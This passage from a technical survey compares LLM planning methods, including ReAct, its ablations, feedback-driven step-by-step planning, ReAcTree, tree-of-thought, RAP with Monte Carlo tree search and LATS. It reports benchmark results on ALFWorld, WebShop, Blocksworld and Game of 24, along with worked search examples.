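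Each method was tested with six prompts on 134 new games. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of the games and the best Act prompt in 45%. ReAct averaged 57% across its prompts, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best Act prompt. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the state of the house or failed to break the goal into parts.

Another test used WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a product that meets a description, such as a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below $140. On 500 requests, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time and Act 30.1%. Human experts managed 59.6%.

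The content of the thoughts seemed to matter too. In another ALFWorld condition, the thoughts could only describe the current state and what remained to be done, not reason about where an object might be or how to divide up the goal. The best prompt of this kind reached 53%. However, these thoughts were also more frequent than ReAct's, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their content from that of their frequency.

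### Moving the thoughts, or emptying them

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), at Arizona State University, questioned whether ReAct's thoughts do what they appear to do. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they kept the ALFWorld simulator and edited only the examples in the prompt.

One version merges all the thoughts in each example into a single thought at the beginning. For example, "Now I find a spraybottle" becomes "Once I find a spraybottle". This version is called chain-of-thought, but the model still acts one step at a time and reads real observations. It differs from ReAct mainly in when the model reasons.

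Another version replaced the thoughts with a placebo that contains nothing about the task, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. If the reasoning in the thoughts guides the actions, the placebo should do much worse.

An expanded study by the same researchers, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added the action-only condition and a second version of GPT-4. It gives these success rates:

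| Model | Games | Actions only | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 134 | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 134 | 44.0% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4, older version | 60 | not reported | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4, newer version | 60 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% |

In the 2024 study, moving the thoughts to the front helped all three OpenAI models, with GPT-4 rising from 23.3% to 43.3%. This is good evidence that thoughts don't have to alternate with actions. The fourth model, Claude 3 Opus, fell from 56.6% to 50.0%, but that is a difference of only four games out of 60, which could easily be chance.

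The placebo result is less clear. Three of the four OpenAI models did somewhat better with placebo thoughts than with real ones. The fourth, GPT-3.5 Instruct, fell from 50.7% to 41.0%, although the 2024 study gives a smaller drop, from 44.7% to 41%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence on performance. But with the placebo, Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18, a bigger change than the 12 games GPT-4 gained from moving the thoughts. The researchers report this decline without changing their general conclusion, although Claude did best with ReAct. It would be more accurate to conclude that the content made little difference for some models but mattered for at least one. A later section covers other experiments with meaningless traces.

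The largest gap in the table is for the newer GPT-4, which succeeded in 70.0% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with ReAct. This is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found with PaLM. One transcript from Bhambri and colleagues shows how thoughts can hurt performance. The model had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil, but then wrote that it needed to find another shelf because shelf 1 was empty. It rejected shelf 2 because it held a mug. After more thoughts like these, it began to write doubts about the task itself, and it failed. When the model did all its reasoning at the start, it succeeded at the same task.

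Some of these scores also depend on formatting. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, scored zero in every ALFWorld condition because it wrote explanations where the simulator expected a command. The researchers could have extracted the commands with a program, but they held every model to the same format.

They also ran WebShop, where no model succeeded more than 8% of the time with any prompt, compared with 40% in the original study. They suspect that their randomly chosen requests were less similar to the example in the prompt. With success rates this low, the differences between prompts mean little.

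### The examples matter more than the thoughts

Verma and colleagues argue that ReAct works mainly because the examples in the prompt closely resemble the task. ALFWorld has six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, heating it, or putting two objects in the same place. The original prompts always used two examples of the type the model was about to attempt.

In the 2024 study, success fell to between 0% and 6.6% for all four models when both examples in the prompt came from a different type of task. When the prompt had one example of each of the six task types, success stayed close to normal for the three models that could fit them all. So irrelevant examples did little harm as long as the prompt also included a relevant one.

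This may be partly because the examples also teach the simulator's commands. A model that has only seen examples of putting objects away may not know how to phrase a command to heat something. But unfamiliar commands can't explain all the failures. Heating an object also involves finding it and putting it somewhere, yet GPT-3.5 Instruct's success on a simple putting task fell from 18% to 0% when it was given heating examples. With examples of putting away one object, it succeeded in only 9% of the tasks with two objects, down from 52%.

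When the researchers replaced 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but left the task unchanged, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. Two other models were much less affected. Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%, and GPT-3.5 Instruct from 50.7% to 47.6%.

This dependence isn't specific to ReAct. With all the thoughts placed at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples were of the wrong type. Stechly and colleagues found something similar with Blocksworld examples that were too small or too general. Kambhampati co-wrote that study too, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

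### Separating the thoughts from the feedback

In all these experiments, the model received observations under every condition. To measure how much observations help, a study also needs conditions without them. Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, built a system that translates PDDL problems into English, so they could test many domains without writing every prompt by hand. Their four conditions vary whether the model writes thoughts and whether it writes the whole plan at once or one action at a time with feedback.

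The chain-of-thought condition has thoughts between the actions, so it is essentially ReAct without observations. In the step-by-step conditions, a simulator confirms each legal action. If an action is illegal, the simulator returns the reason, for example that a truck can't leave a location because the truck isn't there, and the model can then try something else.

Stein and colleagues presented results for GPT-4 at a workshop of ICAPS 2024, a conference on automated planning. The problems came from 12 domains, with 20 per domain, and the shortest solutions had between 3 and 20 actions. In the 2025 version of the paper, Stein and colleagues used GPT-4o on 13 domains and averaged five runs. These are the numbers of problems solved:

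| Condition | GPT-4, of 240 | GPT-4o, of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, no thoughts | 60 (25%) | 100 (38%) |
| Whole plan, with thoughts | 77 (32%) | 125 (48%) |
| One action at a time, no thoughts | 147 (61%) | 174 (67%) |
| ReAct | 173 (72%) | 194 (75%) |

Adding thoughts increased the number of problems solved by 17 to 26, both with and without feedback. Acting step by step with feedback increased it by 69 to 96, about three to five times as much.

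The feedback was useful even though a perfect reasoner could have deduced almost all of it from the prompt, which described the rules and the full initial state. The simulator caught errors and worked out the consequences of actions so that the model didn't have to.

The step-by-step conditions also let the model try again after an illegal action, up to a limit of 24 steps in the workshop study, whereas a single illegal action ruins a plan written in advance. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Still, extra attempts alone don't solve many problems. A program that picked legal actions at random, with the same step limit, solved about 29 of the 240.

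These results seem to conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, whose models did worse when planning step by step because they tended to stop too early. Here the simulator checked after every action whether the model had reached the goal, and the tasks were often much longer, so errors had more time to build up. Step-by-step planning probably helps most when the feedback explains what went wrong and the model can't easily mistake one successful step for the end of the task.

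The results behind these averages also differ widely between domains. In Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and send back data, GPT-4o solved none of the 20 problems when it wrote the plan in advance and 18 when it received feedback, with or without thoughts in both cases. In Depot, which combines moving crates by truck with stacking them, it solved none without thoughts or feedback, 5 with either one alone, and 13 with both. In Floortile, it solved none under any condition.

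Feedback didn't make up for the loss of familiar words, either. When the Blocksworld actions and facts had generic names such as "action1" and "predicate1", GPT-4o solved no problems, whether it wrote whole plans or acted step by step without thoughts.

The 2025 paper also has results for 675 problems from planning competitions. Chain-of-thought solved 66 and ReAct solved 179. A conventional planner solved all 675, but only because the researchers had removed the problems it couldn't solve. Simple breadth-first search, which tries all short plans before longer ones, solved 412. ReAct's successes were concentrated in 14 of the 41 domains, and in the other 27 it solved only 18 of 482 problems.

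### How often should an agent stop to reason?

Experiments so far have had the model act without reasoning, reason once at the start, reason whenever it chooses, or reason before every action. Bode, Pätzold and colleagues (2024) compared some of these approaches directly in *A Comparison of Prompt Engineering Techniques for Task Planning and Execution* and measured how long they took.

Their simulated robot moves between four rooms. It can drive to a room, look for objects, grasp one, put one down, or declare that it has finished. The tasks were:

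- **Fetch:** bring a pen from the study.
- **Conditional:** bring a pen if there is a spoon in the kitchen, and otherwise bring a comb.
- **Equals:** for every orange in the kitchen, move one fork to the parlor.
- **Distribute:** spread the pens so that every room has at least one.

In the chain-of-thought condition, the model wrote a plan in words before acting and wrote a new one after every 15 actions. With ReAct, it reasoned before every action. Both methods received feedback from the simulator. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo, with 20 runs per task and one solved example in the prompt:

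| Task | No reasoning | Chain-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 100%, 11 s | 100%, 15 s | 100%, 31 s |
| Conditional | 100%, 16 s | 100%, 21 s | 100%, 31 s |
| Equals | 70%, 22 s | 65%, 26 s | 95%, 66 s |
| Distribute | 65%, 32 s | 80%, 37 s | 70%, 64 s |

On the two easy tasks, reasoning added time without improving results. ReAct did clearly better on Equals, where the model has to remember a count while it repeats the same trip. But the solved example in the prompt was also an Equals task, so this result may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The differences on Distribute were three runs or fewer and could be due to chance. Bode and colleagues found no clear winner between chain-of-thought and ReAct, although ReAct took about twice as long on average.

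With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the example helped more than the reasoning. Adding the example without any reasoning raised success on Fetch from 22% to 100%, while chain-of-thought without the example reached only 46%.

How often an agent should reason seems to depend on the model and the task. Reasoning before every action is hard to justify as a default because it didn't reliably beat reasoning once at the start and was always slower.

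### What each step costs

An agent also has to read its own history again before every action. If the original prompt has P tokens and each step adds s tokens, then n steps require the model to read this many:

nP + s · n(n − 1) / 2

With a 2,000-token prompt, 50 new tokens per step and 30 steps, the model reads 81,750 tokens in total. A model that writes the whole plan at once reads the prompt only once. Thoughts add tokens to each step, and the model must read them again at every later step. Providers can reduce this repeated processing by caching text that hasn't changed, but the agent still has to wait for 30 separate responses.

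Input tokens also far outnumber output tokens in real runs. Verma and colleagues estimate that 134 ALFWorld games used about 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens, or roughly 104,000 and 1,100 per game.

### Splitting a long task into smaller loops

A long history can also confuse the model, because observations from one part of a task stay in the prompt while it works on another. To try to avoid this, *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits the task among several ReAct agents, each with its own goal and history.

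The process starts with a single agent. Besides writing thoughts and taking actions, it can divide its goal into smaller ones and create an agent for each. If the task is to bring a pudding and a juice to the coffee table, for example, one agent can look for the pudding and another for the juice. When an agent divides its goal, it also chooses how to combine the parts:

- **Sequence:** carry out the parts in order, and stop if one fails.
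- **Fallback:** try the parts in order until one succeeds.
- **Parallel:** carry out all the parts, whatever happens to the others, and take a majority vote on whether the whole succeeded.

With separate histories, the agent looking for juice can't see that another agent has already found some in the fridge. Choi and colleagues therefore added a shared memory that records where the agents have seen each object.

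They tested the method on 100 household tasks that span several rooms. To be fair to ReAct, they also gave it the location memory. These are the shares of tasks completed in full by three of the seven models they tested:

| Model | ReAct | ReAct with memory | ReAcTree | ReAcTree with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 13% | 18% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26% | 31% | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 33% | 32% | 58% |

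Splitting the task helped Llama 3.1 70B very little until the agents could share their observations. Memory added 26 points to ReAcTree but only 3 to ordinary ReAct, which already had all its observations in one history. With memory, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using ReAcTree also did better than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model using ReAct.

Some of the improvement may come from more closely matched examples. Before an agent starts, the system searches past runs for similar goals and puts those runs in the prompt. A past search for juice is a closer match for "find the juice" than a long run that involved juice, pudding and a coffee table. ALFWorld results depended so much on similar examples that closer matches could matter as much as the shorter histories.

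The branches in ReAcTree are parts of a single attempt, which the agents actually execute. Despite its name, the method doesn't explore alternative plans and keep the best one. Choi and colleagues chose this design because a robot can't always undo its actions. After slicing an apple, for example, it can't return to the whole apple and try another branch.

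## How do tree-of-thought and reasoning-via-planning search for a plan?

Tree-of-thought and reasoning-via-planning both explore several partial plans before anyone carries out an action. The model writes down a possible next step and goes back if it decides that the step leads nowhere. It can take back any step while it is still planning, whereas a robot cannot undo every action.

In both methods, an ordinary program runs the search. It stores the tree, selects which partial plan to extend next, and calls the language model for small tasks such as suggesting or scoring a step. The model keeps no state between calls, so each prompt has to contain all the information needed for its task.

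### Growing a tree of partial plans

In the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Tree of Thoughts*. The root of the tree is the problem, and each branch adds a "thought", a piece of text that takes the solution a step further. In a crossword, a thought was a word to fill in. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, it was a line of arithmetic. The researchers recommend thoughts that are small enough for the model to produce several good and different ones, but large enough for it to judge whether they are likely to lead to a solution.

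For the three blocks, a thought could be a whole move, such as "move A onto B", which covers two actions. The six-action plan then takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

The program can get candidate thoughts by sending the same prompt several times and relying on random sampling for variety, or by asking for a list of options in one call. Yao and colleagues prefer the list when thoughts are short, because separate samples would often be identical. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, warns that lists can also lack variety, since chat models tend to produce the same few very likely options.

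The model then judges the candidates. It can rate each partial plan separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can vote by comparing several partial plans in one prompt and picking the most promising. The program can repeat either kind of prompt to reduce noise. In the Game of 24, it asked for three ratings of every thought. Voting is useful when quality is hard to put a number on, as in creative writing, but it only compares the plans in that prompt, so the program can't use the result to compare them with plans elsewhere in the tree.

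Here is part of a tree for the blocks problem, with invented labels and a limit of three moves:

```
start: C is on A, B is on the table
|
|-- C to the table            likely
|     |-- A onto B            likely
|     |     `-- (no third move reaches the goal)
|     `-- B onto C            likely
|           `-- A onto B      goal reached
|
|-- C onto B                  unlikely
`-- B onto C                  unlikely
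```

Yao and colleagues tested two ways of exploring such a tree. At each level, their breadth-first version extends every surviving plan, scores the results and keeps the best b. Sharon classifies this as beam search, because ordinary breadth-first search would keep every plan. With five extensions per plan, ordinary breadth-first search would have 15,625 plans after six levels, while a beam of b = 5 scores at most 25 per level.

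If b = 2, the program keeps both of the "likely" plans at the second level. The plan that puts A on B is a dead end because no third move can reach the goal, but the other plan reaches it. If b = 1, the program has to choose between two plans with the same label. If it keeps the one with A on B, it permanently discards the only route to a three-move solution.

The depth-first version follows the most promising plan until it is complete or its score falls to a threshold. The program then returns to the previous state and tries the next option. In the example, it might move C to the table and A onto B. If the model correctly labels this branch "impossible" because one more move can't be enough, the program returns to the state with all three blocks on the table and moves B onto C instead. If the model wrongly labels the branch "likely" because half of the goal holds, the program wastes time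 on some useless third moves before it goes back, but it can still find the solution. Wrongly labeling the move of B onto C "impossible" is worse, because the program then discards the solution.

This second error happened in the crosswords. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words that it didn't recognize, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", so the program pruned branches that contained the solution. Without pruning, the search did worse overall but came across the solutions to three games that it couldn't solve with pruning.

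### Tree-of-thought as heuristic search

Sharon describes tree-of-thought in the terms of automated planning, where researchers have studied tree search for decades. A state is the problem plus all the thoughts so far. A node contains a state, a link to its parent, and two numbers: the cost g of the path so far, for example in moves, and a heuristic estimate h of the cost remaining. Their sum, f = g + h, estimates the total cost of a plan through that node, so the search normally extends the node with the lowest f first. A separate goal test, which can be a simulator, a short program or the model itself, decides whether a plan is finished.

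The choice of h matters a lot. The table below gives two versions of h for each of the three possible first moves in the blocks problem. The first is the true number of moves remaining, and the second is the number of parts of the goal that don't hold yet.

| First move | g | Moves remaining | f | Unmet parts of the goal | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C onto B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
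| B onto C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking the moves by true distance puts the right move first, but ranking them by unmet parts of the goal puts the worst move first. That move leaves B on C, as the goal requires, but it also leaves A under both of the other blocks. A beam of b = 1 would keep this move and discard the other two.

However, a misleading score does much less harm if the program keeps the alternatives. A*, a classical algorithm, always extends the node with the lowest f and keeps all the others for later. It is guaranteed to find a shortest plan if h never overestimates the number of moves remaining. The same count of unmet parts meets this condition, since one move can satisfy at most one part of this goal. A* would try B onto C first, find that the only possible next move raises f to 4, and switch to the other branches.

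Language models' scores usually offer no such guarantee. They tend to estimate the chance of success instead of the number of remaining steps. A program can turn a probability p into a cost by taking −log p, but this doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Sharon found no surveyed system that calculated h from an explicit model of the domain. Some used calculation or a simulator to check finished answers, but not to estimate the distance to the goal.

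Searching with a language model has two other complications that rarely arise in classical search. First, extending the same node twice can produce different branches, because the model samples its suggestions. Second, different texts can describe the same situation. Moving B onto C and then back to the table returns the blocks to where they started, but the program treats the result as a new node because the text is two moves longer. Unless the program can determine the arrangement from the text, it may search the same possibilities again.

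### The model as its own simulator

Reasoning-via-planning, or RAP, makes the arrangement explicit. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, use one language model in two roles. As an agent, it suggests actions. As a world model, it predicts the state that an action will produce. With c and c′ as the prompts for the two roles, the model samples

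aₜ ~ p(a | sₜ, c)

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(s | sₜ, aₜ, c′)

where sₜ is the current state and aₜ the action. In Blocksworld, the second prompt contains the rules, some examples of how an action changes the state, and the current case. For "unstack C from A", the model writes that the hand now holds C, that C is no longer clear, and that A is now clear. The program then updates the list of facts. The result resembles the progression proof that Stechly and colleagues tested, but each predicted state is also a node that the search can return to.

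In the Blocksworld experiments, the program listed the legal actions in the current predicted state, so the model didn't have to generate them. Chain-of-thought had no such list, so comparing the two methods doesn't measure the effect of the search alone.

RAP also needs a reward for each step. Hao and colleagues describe four kinds:

- the likelihood of the action, which is the log probability that the model assigns to it
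- confidence in the predicted state, measured by sampling several predictions and calculating the share that agree with the most common one
- self-evaluation, which is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct
- a heuristic specific to the task, such as how many parts of the goal hold in the predicted state

For Blocksworld, reasoning-via-planning combined the action likelihood with the number of satisfied goals, and added a very large reward when the whole goal holds. The paper reports that the action likelihood was more informative near the goal than far from it. Counting satisfied goals, as described above, rewards putting A on B too early. Still, with both rewards the method solved 88% of the problems in one test, compared with 46% for likelihood alone and 21% for the goal count alone.

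### Monte Carlo tree search

RAP chooses where to search with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that became famous through programs that play Go. Instead of relying on one judgment of each branch, it tries many possible continuations and keeps statistics on how they turned out. For each action a in state s, it stores a value Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward, and a count of visits. Each iteration has four phases:

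1. Selection: starting from the root, the program repeatedly chooses a branch until it reaches a node that it hasn't extended yet.
2. Expansion: the program adds possible actions there, and the model predicts the state after each one.
3. Simulation: the program continues from one of the new states to the goal or a depth limit. At each step, RAP takes the candidate with the highest immediate reward, leaving out rewards that are expensive to calculate.
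4. Back-propagation: the program uses the rewards along the path to update Q for every action on it.

During selection, the program chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(child))

where N(s) is the number of visits to the current state, N(child) is the number of visits to the state that the action leads to, and w is a constant. The first term favors branches that have done well. The second favors branches that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit. An action with no visits has no record, so RAP uses a cheap immediate reward as a first estimate of its Q.

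Suppose that C is already on the table, that the search has passed through this state 10 times, and that w = 1. The two main options have these invented statistics:

| Next action | Q | Visits | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | 0.60 | 7 | 0.60 + √(ln 10 / 7) ≈ 1.17 |
| Pick up B | 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 + √(ln 10 / 3) ≈ 1.33 |

Picking up A has the better record because A can go straight onto B, which satisfies half of the goal. Earlier visits to the branch that picks up B might have gone badly because the simulation then put B on A. The rule still selects picking up B, because the search has explored that option less. This time, the simulation might stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on B. The predicted state would then satisfy the whole goal, and the large reward would raise Q for every action on the path, including the first, "unstack C from A".

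RAP gets out of the dead end without having to take A off B, because every iteration starts again from the root and can go another way. If this attempt had failed too and Q had stayed at 0.45, the search would have tried B only once more before going back to A.

The constant w controls this balance. With w below about 0.5, the program would have picked up A in this example. A very high w would make it spread its visits almost evenly, largely regardless of earlier results.

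Hao and colleagues report a similar case. Chain-of-thought put an orange block on a red block first, which got in the way of the other part of the goal. RAP made the same mistake in its early iterations, then explored other paths and found a plan that worked. When the iterations run out, the program must choose one plan from the tree. It can follow the highest Q at each step or take the most visited path, but Hao and colleagues found that choosing the path from the iteration with the highest reward often worked best.

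Search methods also differ in how they update Q. Averaging makes one lucky result count for less, but it can also hide a good plan in a branch with many bad ones. Taking the maximum gives a branch full credit for its best result. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, recommend the maximum when a reliable test can confirm success, as in programming, and averages when the results are noisy. Some later systems also add the model's probability for an action to the selection rule, so the search tries likely actions sooner.

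### When the simulator is wrong

All of this takes place in a world that the model imagines. Suppose that, after "unstack C from A", the world model wrongly predicts that C is on the table and the hand is empty. The search can then find this plan:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Pick up B.
3. Stack B on C.
4. Pick up A.
5. Stack A on B.

Every step is legal in the predicted states, and the goal holds at the end, so RAP gives the plan its largest reward. But in the real problem, the hand is still holding C at step 2, so VAL would reject the plan there. More iterations won't necessarily help, because every branch below the wrong state starts from the same mistake. The search may favor such mistakes, since this one makes the plan one action shorter than any valid plan.

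An error in the other direction can prevent the search from finding a solution. If the world model fails to record that removing C makes A clear, "pick up A" won't appear on the list of legal actions, and the search can't reach the six-action plan however long it runs.

The confidence reward catches some of these errors, but only if the model's predictions differ. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its confidence is 100%. A final check by VAL or a simulator would reject the five-action plan. But as Sharon notes, the goal test in the original RAP compares the goal with the state that the model itself predicted.

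Better information can make the predictions more reliable. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as world models, describes LWM-Planner, which collects facts from earlier interactions and uses them to propose actions, predict their results and estimate their value.

Uncertain outcomes cause a different problem. *PlanU* (2025) criticizes search methods that sample several predictions from the world model and keep only the most common one. In its example, if a basketball player scores on 40% of shots, most predictions will be misses, so the tree will contain only a miss. The search would then treat shooting as certain to fail, even if it is the best option. This problem doesn't arise in Blocksworld, where each action has only one possible result.

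Wrong scores affect RAP as well as tree-of-thought. RAP can recover from an unlucky simulation by trying the branch again, but repetition doesn't correct a reward that is consistently wrong. Wei and colleagues warn that, with a poor reward, more search can lower accuracy because it gives the program more chances to find bad plans that score well.

### What each method keeps

*LLM Reasoners* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods as searches for a sequence of actions that maximizes the total reward, Σ r(sₜ, aₜ). The methods differ mainly in the state s and the way the program searches.

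In tree-of-thought, the state is the text of the problem and the steps so far. To judge whether "move A onto B" is legal, the model has to work out from the earlier moves where everything is now. In RAP, the prompt already contains the predicted state, so the program can leave out the history. After C is on the table, for instance, it can present the rest as a new problem with all the blocks on the table and four actions to go. Hao and colleagues also shortened the solved examples as the search went deeper, so that the examples still resembled the remaining problem, and found that this helped considerably.

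Tree-of-thought's beam search permanently deletes weak branches, while RAP keeps them and may return to them. This difference matters less in a search with only 10 or 20 iterations, as in the original experiments, because RAP may never get back to a branch that started badly. RAP's flexibility is most useful when an early score is misleading and the search runs long enough to correct it.

Tree-of-thought works with any model that can write a score or cast a vote. The original RAP needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, and *Cost-Awareness in Tree-Search LLM Planning* (2025) points out that these aren't available for proprietary models. That paper instead has the model rate each action in words, which the program converts to numbers, from 0.01 for "Impossible" to 1.00 for "Almost Certain". Another option is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree. Chen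 and colleagues ran a version of RAP on disaster workflows that scores steps by this self-consistency and by their usefulness.

These changes matter when comparing results, because "RAP" can refer to searches with quite different rewards. A written rating and a token probability measure different things. Blocksworld's list of legal actions and its goal count also don't carry over automatically to tool workflows.

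### Search with real observations

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, which combines Monte Carlo tree search with ReAct and replaces RAP's world model with the real environment. At each node, the model suggests several actions, the program tries them, and the environment returns an observation for each. The model sees these observations before it scores the results. The value of a node is λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s), where LM is the model's score, SC measures how often the model suggests the same action, and λ sets the balance between them. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong, and the program includes this in later prompts.

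With real observations, the search no longer risks relying on imagined states, but it has to return to earlier states of the environment to try other branches. For a text-only task, the program can do this by restoring an earlier version of the prompt. For other tasks, the environment has to be reversible or easy to reset, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge isn't always the case.

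## When does search find better plans, and at what cost?

Models that almost never solved Blocksworld problems with direct prompting have solved at least half of them with tree search. But the largest gains came when ordinary code helped by, for example, listing the legal actions or checking whether the goal had been reached. When a language model has to judge every step without such help, search often does no better than sampling a few complete answers and picking one, and it uses many times as much compute.

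### RAP on Blocksworld

In 2023, Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta, on 201 problems with at most five blocks. They grouped the problems by the length of the shortest plan. These are the shares solved, with the number of problems in brackets:

| Method | 2 actions (30) | 4 actions (57) | 6 actions (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CoT", LLaMA-33B | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| "CoT", LLaMA-33B, best of 10 plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
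| RAP, LLaMA-33B, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, LLaMA-33B, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| "CoT", GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |

With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of all the problems. LLaMA-33B without search solved about 3%, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved about 48%. Nearly all of RAP's lead over GPT-4 came from the shorter problems. On the six-action problems, the gap was only two or three problems out of 114.

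Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. In the "best of 10" row, the model wrote ten plans and got credit if any of them worked. If each attempt at a two-action problem had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 84% of the time. The actual rate was 23%, so the model mostly failed on the same problems each time.

The chain-of-thought baseline is weaker than its name suggests because it has no reasoning trace. The prompt shows four problems, each followed by a bare list of actions, and the model writes another such list. Hao and colleagues call this chain-of-thought because the model writes the plan step by step, but most other researchers would call it direct prompting. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RAP beats written reasoning. A good trace might have narrowed the gap, since demonstrating a general method helped GPT-4 a lot in Stechly and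 colleagues' experiment.

RAP also had the list of legal actions described in the previous section. This helps a lot because language models often can't identify which actions are possible in a given state, as *ACPBench Hard* found. With the list, RAP could still choose a bad action, but not one that was illegal in its predicted state.

But the list was not enough. RAP succeeded only 2% of the time with no reward to guide the search, and 14% when the only reward was the model's own judgment of whether each step was correct. Adding that judgment to the action likelihood and the goal count raised success only slightly, from 88% to 91%. Many practical tasks have no list of goal conditions for a program to count, so RAP's 46% success rate with the action likelihood alone may better indicate how it would perform on them.

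Hao and colleagues also ran ten iterations of RAP on a larger set of about 600 problems, using Llama 2 70B. With random examples in the prompt, RAP solved 51% of the problems and direct prompting solved 5%. When the examples had plans of the same length as the test problem, the figures rose to 65% and 8%. On problems that needed 12 actions, RAP solved only 9% with random examples and 32% with matched ones.

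RAP's advantage was much smaller in arithmetic, where it had no legal actions or goal conditions to rely on. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, LLaMA-33B got 48.6% right with ten iterations of RAP and 46.8% with self-consistency over ten samples. Combining the answers from all the iterations raised RAP's accuracy to 51.6%.

### Tree-of-thought on puzzles and writing

Yao and colleagues first tested tree-of-thought on puzzles and creative writing, not on problems with preconditions and effects. In their best-known result, on 100 difficult Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 7.3% with direct prompting, 4.0% with chain-of-thought and 74% with a tree that kept the best five partial solutions at each level. When the tree kept only the best one, GPT-4 still solved 45%.

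The puzzle suits search because a bad first step makes it impossible to reach 24. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed this way after the first line of arithmetic. Tree-of-thought could compare several first steps before choosing one.

A fairer comparison gives chain-of-thought more attempts. When Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains per game and counted a success if any of them was right, GPT-4 solved 49%. This strategy is realistic for this puzzle because a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24. Tree-of-thought still did better, but *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that it used about 70 nodes per game and four model calls per node, or roughly 280 calls per game.

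In five-by-five crosswords, tree-of-thought got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain-of-thought, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. In the creative writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence. In a blind comparison, some of the researchers preferred the tree-of-thought passage in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the two about equal in the other 38. But when GPT-4 rated the passages for coherence, a much simpler method, in which GPT-4 repeatedly revised its direct answer, scored 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for tree-of-thought.

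Search also had less room to improve accuracy where chain-of-thought already worked. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

### All the methods on one benchmark

Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, introduced Sys2Bench, which runs chain-of-thought, self-consistency, tree-of-thought and RAP on 11 kinds of task. Self-consistency took a vote among five samples. On planning tasks, tree-of-thought kept the best ten partial plans at each level, and RAP ran up to ten iterations. These are the Blocksworld results:

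| Model | Self-consistency | Tree-of-thought | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 4.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.1% | 19.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.2% | 23.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 12.4% | not tested |

With the smallest model, which has 8B parameters, RAP scored more than three times as high as tree-of-thought. With the large models, tree-of-thought did far worse than a simple vote. Parashar and colleagues ran RAP only on the 8B model because it needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it is unknown whether RAP would have helped the others.

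The paper doesn't report whether RAP again received the list of legal actions. It attributes tree-of-thought's failures partly to the models proposing wrong actions, and the list would have prevented many of those errors. If only RAP had the list, part of its lead over tree-of-thought came from the list rather than the search algorithm.

The decline between the 8B and 70B models is also hard to interpret because tree-of-thought scored steps with token probabilities for the 8B model but with written ratings from 1 to 10 for all the larger models. The ratings may have guided the search less well.

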